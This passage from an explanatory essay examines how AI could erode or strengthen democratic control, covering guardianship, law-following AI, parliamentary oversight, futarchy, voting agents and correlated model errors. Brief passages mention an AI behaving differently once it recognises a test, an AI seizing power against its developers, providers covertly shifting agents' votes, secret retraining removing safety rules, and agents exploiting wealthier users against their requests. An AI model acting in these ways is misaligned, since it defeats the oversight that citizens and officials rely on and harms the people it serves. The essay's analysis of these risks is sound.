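The best historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite research showing that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, while the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed. In an interview with Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud also drew a comparison with the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but most of them gained little of the enormous new wealth that industrialisation created. Kings often kept the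 throne as their role changed from absolute rule to ceremonial duties.

The shift could begin when a ministry adopts AI because it is cheaper, because rival countries have it, or because software does not build its own power base. Ministers ask it what to propose, then how to word the law, then what the existing law means. They still vote, so on paper the government is only AI-assisted. Citizens might respond by voting for a share of AI profits, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could backfire, because living on state payments gives people less leverage over the state and gives the state more leverage over them.

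Decisions may also move upwards within an organisation. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig revisit Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because the relevant knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. They argue that AI can turn much of this knowledge into data that others can own and transfer, and can help the centre process far more of it, which weakens the case for leaving decisions with local people. For example, a school's head teacher might control the timetable because only she knows which classes are struggling. If software sends that information to the ministry every evening, the ministry has less reason to leave the timetable to her. This argument is about efficient organisation, mainly in the economy, and AI could have the opposite effect where it gives a small office expertise that only the ministry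 used to have. People may also stop sharing what they know once they see that they lose authority by doing so.

History only partly supports the prediction that states neglect people they don't need. Norway earns a great deal from oil but is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work, but politicians are afraid to offend them, which suggests that votes give people some influence even when the state doesn't need their work. However, those states still need taxes from the pensioners' children, and no country has yet tested whether votes alone would be enough to prevent neglect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume technology will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That may not hold, because the disorder that such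 a loss might cause could slow the technology down.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions able to change the arrangement. To show that disempowerment would be permanent, one has to explain how people would lose each of these. Kulveit and colleagues explain why governments would have less reason to preserve them, but this does not fully explain how they would disappear.

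### Could AI be a good guardian?

Some people would accept a loss of control if the AI ruled well. We already let doctors and engineers make decisions that we could not make ourselves. An aligned AI would know more than any cabinet and would have no interests of its own, so people might live longer and more freely under it than under the governments they elect. The argument is most persuasive in an emergency. If new weapons became so easy to make that only constant surveillance could prevent a disaster, people might prefer surveillance by an incorruptible AI to surveillance by a human secret police. Some would limit the AI to a fixed term, after which citizens could renew it, replace it or abolish the office.

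The political scientist Robert Dahl answered an older form of this argument in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He called it guardianship, after the rulers in Plato's *Republic*, and said that guardians would need to know what is good for people, know how to achieve it, and be reliably willing to do it. His main objections are these:

1. Expertise does not settle political questions, such as how much risk a society should accept for how much benefit.
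2. Adults are usually better judges of their own interests than anyone else is. Governments have tended to neglect the interests of people who could not vote.
3. Delegating a decision differs from giving up control. A patient who follows a doctor's advice can still get a second opinion or leave, but the subjects of a guardian can't.
4. Power tends to corrupt those who hold it, and no method of choosing guardians reliably prevents this.

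Dahl also thought that people develop as moral beings by governing themselves, which they could not do under even the best guardian.

AI weakens some of these objections to guardianship. Dahl observed that specialists know little outside their own fields, but one AI system could master many fields. Developers can also test a model's behaviour more thoroughly than voters can test a politician's character, although a model that recognises the test may behave differently in office. An AI that talked to every citizen might learn their interests better than their representatives do, but it could not discover the correct trade-off between a hospital and a bridge if there isn't one. A fixed term protects people only if they can still remove the guardian when it ends, which is the point in dispute.

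In *Ant-aligned humans*, Conitzer identifies a difficulty that remains even if the guardian is obedient. Suppose ants had managed to align humans with their own interests. Humans can do things for which ants have no concepts, so it is unclear what following the ants' wishes would mean. A superintelligent guardian might face options that fit our concepts just as poorly. It could not just put them to a vote, because it would first have to choose how to describe them, and its description might determine the result.

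A narrower defence of AI rule compares it with human dictatorship. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, who has also written about AI-enabled coups, points out that a person who seizes absolute power is likely to be unusually ruthless, while developers at least try to train AI systems to be considerate. But even a tyrant shares some human needs and affections, and an AI that took power against its developers' wishes would be one whose training had failed. The comparison helps in deciding which danger to work on first, but it gives an elected government no reason to hand power to AI, since its citizens live under neither kind of dictator.

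### Replacing the people who refuse

If automation removes the official who would have refused an illegal order, developers could try to build the refusal into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents, especially those working for governments, to obey the law even when users tell them to break it. An automated police force would then reject an order to arrest the opposition. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend similar rules. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI systems, like lawyers or financial advisers, should have a duty to be loyal to the people they serve, be open about their actions and obtain informed consent for important decisions.

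A rule that military AI systems must obey the law would help most against crude abuses, where the law is clear, but coups tend to happen when it is unclear. If two people claim to have won an election, a law-following army has to decide whose orders are lawful, which amounts to choosing the president. A leader with a compliant parliament can change the law before giving an order that would have been illegal. Anyone who can secretly retrain the systems can remove the rule, so somebody outside the chain of command would have to inspect every update.

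Fisher therefore proposes that legislatures and courts also use AI to expand their oversight, while people stay in charge of it. He expects laws alone to fail against an executive with superintelligence. Suppose a ministry's AI makes a million decisions a day and a parliamentary committee has 20 investigators who can each examine 50. Together they can check 0.1% of the decisions. If parliament's own AI screened every decision and passed on the thousand most suspicious, the same investigators could do far more useful work. That works only if parliament's AI detects the ministry AI's mistakes. Models tend to make the same mistakes, as the comparison of 349 of them showed, and a single supplier able to update both systems could make them miss the same things.

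Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, the state and business. They would spread authority among many institutions and build checks and balances among all four centres. They acknowledge that their plan requires a liberal democracy that can already distribute power. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar doubted that existing checks will carry over, because they developed over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities. *Precedents for the unprecedented* argues that an agent with a large enough strategic advantage can make formal checks irrelevant in practice. Separation of powers has worked between bodies of similar ability, so it might restrain several strong systems with different owners, but it offers little protection against one far ahead of the rest.

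### Is there a safe middle range?

Buterin's dilemma leaves a possible safe range between weak and strong systems. For any task, this range exists only if a system becomes reliable before it becomes too capable for officials to check, correct and remove. Nobody has a unit for measuring either level of ability.

For many tasks the range exists. Software that calculates a pension is far quicker and more accurate than a clerk, and any ministry can replace it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* notes that people do not generally lose power by owning software far superior to themselves. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) suggests this is because the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and systems that lack one of the three do not pose the same danger. The pension software has no generality, and an adviser that waits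 for instructions has little autonomy. But a system that ran a whole government would need all three, because it would have to act without waiting for instructions in every field of policy, at least as well as the people it replaced. For that job *c* may be higher than *u*. The dilemma is therefore strongest for AI that sets goals or runs a whole state, and weakest for AI that makes a single, well-defined decision.

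The range can also vanish for less advanced systems, because whether a system can be removed depends on more than its intelligence. For example, a licensing office with 1,000 staff might need at least 500 of them to operate without AI. If it installs a system, freezes it at that version, stops hiring and loses 10% of its remaining staff each year, it will have fewer than 500 by the end of the seventh year and will no longer be able to do without the AI. The upper limit, *u*, will have fallen below the system's ability, even though that ability has not changed. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar problem as a gap between what AI can do and what institutions can control, and point out that systems far more limited than superintelligence can be hard to control if many important decisions depend on them.

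Staying in the range is harder still if the technology passes through it quickly. Fisher says that Go programs played at amateur level for decades, then spent less than a year near the top human level before surpassing everyone. Progress in governing may be slower, because it has no unambiguous score like Go's and an AI can't practise it millions of times against itself. But general ability seems to be rising fast. On the podcast, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported his view that there is no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years.

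Limiting an AI system's authority is probably more practical than limiting its ability. A government could in principle keep a model its officials understand instead of installing each new one, but that would give attackers a fixed target and might leave the government behind rival states that upgrade. A city could instead let a better model write recommendations while officials kept the power to award contracts, as long as enough of them could still judge a bid without AI. Such limits are easier to agree on before anyone depends on the system. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates sharply. The city might therefore specify in its first contract for the system how many trained officers it will keep and how often they must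 run the office with the AI switched off.

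## How AI could help many people decide for themselves

Trained officers and regular drills would let a city switch its AI off, but they wouldn't give citizens any more say over the bridge. Buterin thinks AI could give them more. In his 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, he proposed that people keep the rules of a decision simple and run them themselves, while many AIs compete under those rules rather than being appointed to office. People say what counts as a good answer, anyone may enter an AI that tries to supply one, and the rules reward the AIs that come closest.

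The design relies on answers being easier to check than to find. A school may need weeks to make a timetable for 60 teachers, but any parent can see whether the timetable puts one teacher in two rooms at once. People can therefore control an AI that does work they could not do themselves. Credible neutrality also requires people to be able to see that nobody has rigged the rules, which is easier when the rules are simple.

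Political decisions are generally harder to check than timetables. A councillor can quickly confirm that a budget adds up, but not that it is wise. Most of Buterin's mechanisms provide other ways to check decisions. Owners can correct an AI agent that votes against their wishes, markets pay out once the results are known, and juries examine a small sample of an AI's answers.

### Agents that vote for one person

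*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) traces the idea of a voting agent to César Hidalgo, who in 2018 proposed software agents as a middle way between electing representatives and voting on everything oneself. According to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Vitalik Buterin Outlines How AI Could Strengthen Decentralized Governance*, Buterin's version would predict its owner's vote on each proposal from their writing, past conversations and stated preferences. If it referred a question to the owner, it would include the relevant background.

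An agent could decide when to ask its owner about a vote by multiplying its chance of being wrong by the harm a wrong vote would do. A 30% chance of being wrong about the colour of a website would not justify an interruption, but a 5% chance of being wrong about spending half the treasury would. If each of a thousand proposals a year takes twenty minutes to read, an agent that asked about only 2% of them would cut its owner's reading from eight working weeks to less than seven hours. The weak point is the agent's estimate of its own doubt, because it will not ask about a vote if it is wrongly confident.

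Results also depend on what the agent learns from. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing an AI that learned from people's choices with one that followed their written instructions. About three-quarters of the subjects conveyed their preferences at least as well through choices as through instructions. Most subjects (82%) delegated to the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those who chose the instruction-following AI were, on average, wrong about which was better. This is a problem for DAOs, where many members have voted too rarely to leave a useful record, and an agent that learned from a few careless votes would learn to vote carelessly.

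AI agents might change how people behave as well as save them time. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed than in person, perhaps because they had committed themselves before anyone provoked them. It also discusses a theoretical study of agents that stand in for absent voters when residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget. These agents might make the result more representative, but someone would have to decide whether a resident who never asked for an agent should have one.

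### Pooling what people know

Suppose residents vote on a proposed site for the bridge. A third of them know only that the site floods, a third only that traffic would pass a school, and a third only that the riverbank is unstable. Each group thinks the drawback it knows about is tolerable, so everyone votes yes, though they would all have voted no if they had known about all three. Personal agents that copied their owners' opinions would repeat the mistake.

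Buterin therefore wants people to pool what they know before anyone votes. According to the crypto exchange MEXC, he argued that simply averaging people's views can't produce good decisions. A public conversation agent would turn its owner's knowledge into a public statement that leaves out private details. Other software would combine the statements, show where people agree and ask everyone to respond to the result. His model is Pol.is, an online tool that groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements and identifies the statements that win support across groups.

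Pol.is is also popular with the plurality school, whose best-known members are Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl. Their 2024 book *Plurality*, written with many online contributors, rejects both rule by experts with powerful AI and leaving everything to markets. They want technology that helps people cooperate across social differences, and they think a good system should preserve disagreement because it is a source of information.

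Some of the school's mechanisms give extra weight to broad support. In quadratic funding, which Buterin and Weyl designed with Zoë Hitzig, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If one person gives $100, the project receives $100, but if a hundred people give $1 each, it receives $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from a shared matching fund. This favours projects that many people care about, but it also lets one person draw more matching money by posing as many donors, which AI makes easier. Writers in the school have therefore proposed giving less weight to support from people who belong to the same groups.

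AI also makes it easy to flood a forum with proposals. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Personal AI Governance Models* (2026) describes Buterin's remedy, a suggestion market in which each proposal or argument would have its own token, and holders would receive a reward if the group adopted it. An AI that bought the token of an excellent but neglected proposal for 10 cents would make 90 cents if the token paid a dollar, so the market would reward searching through proposals that people ignore. Members could then start with the highest-priced proposals. The prices would reflect what traders expect the group to accept, which may differ from what would be good for it. An agent that both bets and votes would also profit from voting for proposals it had bet on, so a careful design would keep betting and voting separate.

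### Deciding on confidential information

Organisations usually leave salaries, disputes and negotiations to a small committee, because members can't see the papers without making them public. Buterin would instead let each member's agent enter a secure environment, read the papers and send out only its judgement. Neither the member nor anyone else would see what it had read. He relies on several techniques:

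- Multi-party computation lets people calculate a joint result from numbers that they keep secret. Suppose three colleagues want to know their average salary. Each splits their salary into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each colleague. They then announce the totals of the numbers they hold, which add up to their combined pay without revealing anyone's salary. Garbled circuits do a similar job for two parties: one encrypts the steps of the calculation and the other carries them out without being able to read them.
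- Trusted hardware is a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip can provide an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype in which a laptop and a sealed processor in the cloud agree on a fresh secret key for each session, so that a language model can answer without exposing the conversation.
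- A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A member could prove that they are entitled to vote without revealing which account is theirs or how they voted. As Rodrigues notes, this makes bribery harder and stops small holders from copying large ones.

Multi-party computation fails if enough participants collude, and trusted hardware fails if someone breaks into the chip. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* recommends combining them, so that colluders would also have to defeat the hardware, and the cost of doing that can be estimated in dollars. Buterin hopes for a more general solution called obfuscation, which would produce programs that people could run but not read. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* quotes him as saying that cautious versions would take "longer than the lifetime of the universe" to run.

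Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If an agent rejects a job applicant for a bad reason, the agent's owner can't see the reason and the applicant can't challenge it. An attestation doesn't help, because it proves only which program read the papers.

### Futarchy

In futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's scheme, people vote on a measurable goal and betting markets choose the policy. It suits AI because few people would bother to bet on thousands of small decisions, while software can do so for pennies. Suppose the goal is an index of residents' income and health, and the city must say YES or NO to a bridge. Traders buy and sell three contracts:

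| Contract | Price |
|---|---|
| Pays 1 if the city says YES | 0.40 |
| Pays the value of the goal if YES, else zero | 44 |
| Pays the value of the goal if NO, else zero | 60 |

Each of those contracts pays nothing if the city makes the other choice, so dividing its price by the probability of its decision gives the expected value of the goal. That value is 44 ÷ 0.40 = 110 if the city builds and 60 ÷ 0.60 = 100 if it doesn't, so the city should build, even though that contract has the lower price. Other versions refund all bets on the option the city rejects. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* argues for linked contracts, because money waiting for a possible refund is less useful to traders and discourages them from taking part.

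Critics object that these prices may show what tends to accompany a decision, not what the decision causes. The same three prices could arise in a city where the bridge does harm:

| Economy | Probability | Goal with bridge | Goal without bridge | What the city does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 110 | 115 | Builds |
| Weak | 60% | 95 | 100 | Doesn't build |

The bridge lowers the goal measure by five points whether the economy is good or bad. But the city builds only when the economy is good, so traders correctly expect 110 with a bridge and 100 without one. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the general objection in 2015, using an example in which North Korea's choice of leader affected both an American election and the risk of a nuclear attack.

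Letting the market make the decision does not automatically solve this. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines a city that will toss whichever of two coins has the higher price. Holders of that coin get a dollar if it lands heads, and bets on the other coin are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A trader should want the city to toss coin A but may pay more for coin B, because if B turns out to be bad, others will probably discover this, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. Dynomight also proved that if a payout rule refunds every bet when the price falls below a set level, it cannot make traders always bid their true beliefs, because they have no reason to reveal what they think would happen in the cases where they get their money back.

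In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in the coin example would mislead, but replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set the prices and before someone decides. His remedy is to let people with inside information trade, to announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand, and to act at once. If traders already knew the state of the economy, they would compare 110 with 115, or 95 with 100, and the market would reject the bridge either way. If the right time is uncertain, the city can run a new market at each step, with waiting as a third option. When Bolton Bailey set up a real market on the coins, traders priced coin B far too high until he revealed its nature, but the closing prices were sound. This supports Hanson on timing, but his remedy is harder to use in government because officials often want to be able to change their minds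 when they learn something new.

Another solution is to choose partly at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always taking the highest-priced option can reward dishonest forecasts, and that some randomness can restore honesty. *Replication Markets* (2020) shows how to set the payments, by dividing each one by the probability of the choice that triggered it. A city that chose the less promising option 5% of the time would pay twenty times as much on those occasions. Deliberately choosing the apparently worse option that often is tolerable for decisions about park benches but not about hospitals.

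*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy can profit in certain decision markets by getting a worse option chosen. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to make a proposal look more valuable without benefiting the organisation, and concludes that people must still review proposals. A few people may also settle the details and values of a market that members then routinely approve (*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, 2025), so a group that adopts futarchy still has to watch whoever writes the questions.

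### Distilled human judgement

Futarchy needs a result that someone can measure later. Distilled human judgement is for questions where the only standard is what thoughtful people would say. Suppose a fund wants to divide its money among 10,000 software projects according to how much each has contributed. A jury can't examine them all, but developers can submit AIs that give every project a weight. The jury then compares a small random sample of pairs and might say that project B contributed four times as much as project A.

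Each AI's list receives this penalty, where x_A and x_B are the weights it gave to the two projects:

Penalty = sum over all sampled pairs of (log x_B − log x_A − log juror ratio)²

Suppose one list implies that B contributed three times as much as A, and another implies eight times as much. With natural logarithms and a jury ratio of 4, the penalties are:

- (log 3 − log 4)² = (−0.288)² ≈ 0.083
- (log 8 − log 4)² = (0.693)² ≈ 0.480

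The list that implies a ratio of 3 wins this comparison. Because the penalty is calculated with logarithms, a list that doubles the jury's ratio gets the same penalty as one that halves it. Only ratios affect the score, so a developer can't gain by multiplying every weight by ten.

The fund can find the blend of lists that fits the jury best and pay each developer according to their share of it. This is better than giving the whole reward to the list with the lowest total penalty, which would lead developers to try to copy the leader and make a small improvement. In the example, the best blend gives about 71% of the weight to the list that implies 3 and 29% to the one that implies 8, because 3^0.71 × 8^0.29 is about 4. The second developer still earns 29% of the reward because the two errors are in opposite directions and correct each other. An identical copy adds nothing to the blend, so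 entering the same list twice doesn't increase a developer's total share.

A real contest would fit the blend to hundreds of comparisons, chosen only after entries had closed so that developers couldn't prepare for those pairs. The blend would then set the weights for all 10,000 projects. This lets a few jurors guide thousands of decisions, but it also spreads any prejudice they share to projects they never looked at.

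### When agents vote alike

Suppose a DAO asks 1,000 agents how much their owners would spend on a project, and averages the answers. Each answer is typically off by $20. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average is typically off by about 63 cents. If the agents run on one model, their errors may be correlated, in which case fewer would cancel out.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula from earlier research on juries for the number of independent voters that would be equally reliable:

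Effective voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. For 1,000 agents and a ρ of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10. The average then misses by about $6.35, ten times as much as with independent errors. Adding more agents would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 10. The derivation in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that some uncertainty remains however large the group becomes.

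Measured correlations are higher than 0.1, even between models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models on judging how one sentence relates to another. In the main test, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the models had erred independently. Human annotators weren't fully independent either, but they were worth 5.8 votes on the same measure. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, thirty answers from different models were worth only 1.65 independent answers.

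Many personal agents would be the same model with notes about different owners, and giving them different instructions may not make their judgments more independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that telling one model to use different strategies on competition mathematics problems did not make its answers more independent.

The formula leaves out a good deal:

- It should count only the agents' errors. If 700 owners want a bridge, 700 agents ought to agree, and that agreement is good representation.
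- It ignores any bias that all the agents share. If every agent overstates its owner's wishes by $10, the average will be $10 too high even if their other errors are independent.
- It uses one average correlation, which can hide very different patterns. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) distinguishes judges that all fail together from a vulnerable group that fails together. If 200 of the 1,000 agents make identical errors and the rest err independently, the effective number is about 25, but an auditor who finds the 200 can repair most of the damage.

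The measured correlations also come from questions with the same right answer for everyone. Personal agents read different records and try to predict different people, so their errors may be less alike. But a yes-or-no ballot has only one wrong answer for each voter, so it lacks a safeguard that helps in mathematics. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* notes that the right answer to a mathematics problem can win even if most voters get it wrong, because the right answers match while the wrong ones vary.

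*Hidden Clones* (2026) suggests counting votes by model family, so that a family with many members doesn't dominate. That could suit a panel of AI judges, but in an election it would force everyone who used the same supplier to share one vote. An electoral authority could instead limit how many voters rely on one model. Kim and colleagues found that errors correlate more between models with the same developer or design, so spreading voters across suppliers should help somewhat. But with correlations like Kohli's, even a million agents would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

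### Honesty towards one's own agent

An AI agent can represent people only if they tell it what they want. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this as a game between two people whose agents make a joint decision by averaging their preferences. Each agent starts with an assumption about what people generally want and moves towards its owner's true preference as the owner reveals more. Revealing everything takes more effort than anyone would find worthwhile. Both people therefore hold something back in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing how much they reveal.

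The formulas from the paper's simulations illustrate this effect. Suppose the AI assumes that people want 0, while Alice and Bob both want 3. Each has an incentive to rely on the other's effort, so both reveal only two-thirds of their preference, and their agents settle on 2. If Alice wants 3 and Bob wants −3, each tries harder to stop the other from pulling the decision away, so both reveal eight-ninths. Their agents then settle on 0, the same result Alice and Bob would have reached by voting in person. Agents therefore represent people worst when a group agrees on something unusual.

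In a larger group, each member has less influence and less reason to make the effort to tell their agent what they want. If everyone wants 3 and the other assumptions stay the same, nobody in a group of 18 or more would tell their agent anything. The group would get the AI's default of 0, and the shortage of attention would remain. Buterin's agents would partly avoid this by reading what their owners have already written, which takes no extra effort. Chen and colleagues also show that agents can leave a group better off overall when participating in person takes enough effort, even though the decision fits people's wishes less well.

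Members may also lie to their agents. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) proves that the most a person can gain by lying is the difference in value to them between what the agent does after an honest report and the best thing any report could make it do. Lying therefore gains them nothing exactly when an honest report already leads the agent to take the best action within its reach. Suppose three members want to spend 20, 40 and 90 on a project, and their agents report these figures to a system that takes the average, 50. The member who wants 40 can get that result by telling the agent 10. If the system takes the middle figure instead, the result is 40, and nobody can move it closer to the figure they want by exaggerating. A DAO can remove some of the temptation to lie by changing its voting rule.

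Safety rules can again tempt people to lie to their own agents. In one of Dube's examples, the best bid is half of the true value, but an agent may bid at most 40% of the value its owner reports. The owner can get the best bid by reporting 1.25 times the true value. Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers and found that honest users lost out with every one. According to his theorem, a restriction that changes what the agent does for an honest user must either make lying worthwhile or put the user's best outcome out of reach. A rule that no agent may vote to give its owner more than a fixed sum would put that outcome out of reach, which may be what the group wants.

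A further problem is that people can gain by misleading their own agents when those agents learn from one another. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two firms whose agents repeatedly choose how much to produce. If both firms report their costs truthfully, each earns 1/36. If only one understates its costs, its agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back in response, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. If both understate their costs, each earns only 1/50. In another of the paper's games, misreporting leaves both sides better off. Similar incentives could arise if personal agents negotiated over budgets every week, but not in a single secret ballot, where the agents have nothing to learn from.

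### Control over agents and juries

A provider that can adjust everyone's agent can win a vote more easily that way than by persuading people. If it runs 400 of 1,000 agents and changes 20 of their votes, it can turn a result of 519 to 481 into 499 to 501. Few owners would notice one odd vote among hundreds. An agent can also work against its owner without anyone intending it, because the personal knowledge it needs to vote for them can also be used to exploit them. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) examines personal agents that infer how wealthy their users are and recommend more expensive products to richer ones, even when users ask them not to.

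Members could protect themselves by running open models on their own devices, where the provider can't change them unnoticed. MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* reports that Buterin prefers open models that people can steer and edit as they work, and considers more human input "better for safety". But biases in the downloaded model would remain, and many people would choose a company's service because it is more convenient.

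In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI magnifies the power of whoever uses it, so it can help citizens and campaigners as well as those already in office. They want public institutions to build AI models under democratic control, so that people don't have to depend on a few companies. A public model would need protection from the government that paid for it. If every citizen's agent ran on the state's model, the party in power would have a strong reason to influence its training.

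Citizens could also have a say in how developers build models. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies decisions they could help make, from whether to build a system at all to the choice of data, labels and training goals. The paper treats a finished AI as a voting rule that turns many people's preferences into one result, so researchers can test it as they would an election system. For example, they could check whether it ever rejects an option that everyone prefers. The paper offers ways to evaluate public control but leaves open who would make a company accept it.

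Attackers could also target the jury in distilled human judgement, because a handful of jurors may determine how a fund distributes millions. The squared penalty increases the risk by giving extreme answers more influence. If a bribed juror answers 400 instead of 4, the penalties become about 23.9 for the list that implies 3 and 15.3 for the one that implies 8. That single answer in favour of the worse list outweighs twenty honest answers in favour of the better one. The fund could limit extreme ratios, use the middle answer of several jurors for each pair, and choose jurors at random shortly before they serve. Those measures would do little if the jurors all asked the same language model for advice, since whoever controlled the model could influence them all.

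Even loyal agents and honest juries may leave people with little to do. An owner whose agent has been right for years will probably approve whatever it recommends, and the agent also chooses the background information the owner sees. In his interview with Duvenaud, Wiblin suggested, more hopefully, that people who own all the AIs might receive everything the AIs produce and so be richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud answered that competition could still force everyone into a race to the bottom, even if each person's AI were perfectly loyal. The agents that bargain best might be those whose owners interfere least, and members who insisted on deciding for themselves would then lose out. A DAO could resist this by having every member vote unaided on ten randomly chosen proposals a year before seeing how their agent would have voted. This would take each member little more than three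 hours a year, and any differences between the two sets of votes would show them how well the agent still represented them.

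## Experiments with AI agents that vote for a person

Researchers have already compared people's unaided choices with their agents' choices in tests on voters, students and survey panels, and a DAO could run the same test on its members' votes. The percentages researchers report are easy to misread, because an agent's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of a simple rule. If a member votes yes on 80 of 100 proposals, a program that always votes yes will be right 80% of the time without using any information about that member. An agent should not be expected to reach 100% either, because people often answer differently when they face the same question twice.

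### Predicting one person's choices

The first experiment in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, an October 2026 thesis by Jairo Gudiño-Rosero, comes from a paper he published with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with each person's politics, age, sex, education and location. They gave the models the same kinds of details about the other half and asked which policies those people had preferred. The best model was right about 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

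A baseline that is harder to beat assumes that people always prefer their own candidate's policies. This rule was right 71% of the time about which of Lula's policies left-wing volunteers selected, and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons of this kind. When both policies came from the same candidate, so party loyalty could not predict the choice, the models were right between 65% and 77% of the time. They were less accurate for conservatives, centrists and people without a university education.

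These models had no data on a volunteer's earlier choices, so they described types of voter more than individuals. They had also learned from other volunteers' opinions of the same 67 policies, which an agent facing a new issue could not do. Some gave consistent answers less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies.

One might expect an agent to do much better once it knows its owner. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested this with digital twins, which are models that try to answer new questions as a particular person would. Its measure of accuracy gives partial credit for near misses:

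| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detailed personal data | 0.748 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 |

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. The personal data made the twins somewhat better at predicting whose answers would be higher or lower than other people's, but detailed information about a person added very little beyond their age, sex and so on.

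Building agents from interviews may work better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study that divided each agent's accuracy by the person's consistency over two weeks. On a general survey, agents built from interviews scored 0.83 and agents that knew only demographics scored 0.74. For someone who repeats 80% of their answers, a score of 0.83 means the agent gets about 66% right. Agents in the same study scored only 0.66 in economic games, which are closer to bargaining than a survey is.

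*Training AI to Govern for Us*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes an experiment in which thirty Stanford undergraduates tried to teach agents through conversation. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing why their teachers wanted the answers. Each student then discussed their views with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept notes and later voted on the same proposals. On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time. Hall compares this with 50% for coin tosses, but gives no figure for an agent that always votes with the class majority. That agent would have scored 70% if the average proposal split the class 70 to 30.

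Two agents matched their students on all ten votes. One student noticed that her agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered, so she asked it for ten questions she would find hard. The other made his agent argue with him. The agents did better than chance, and if each was right 62% of the time, about one class in 40 would have at least two perfect scores by luck. The two techniques may have helped, but it would take a larger class to test them properly. The exercise also showed that on many issues the students did not know what they thought, a problem that no technique for extracting opinions can solve. They sometimes felt they were letting Claude think for them.

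### Errors that lean one way

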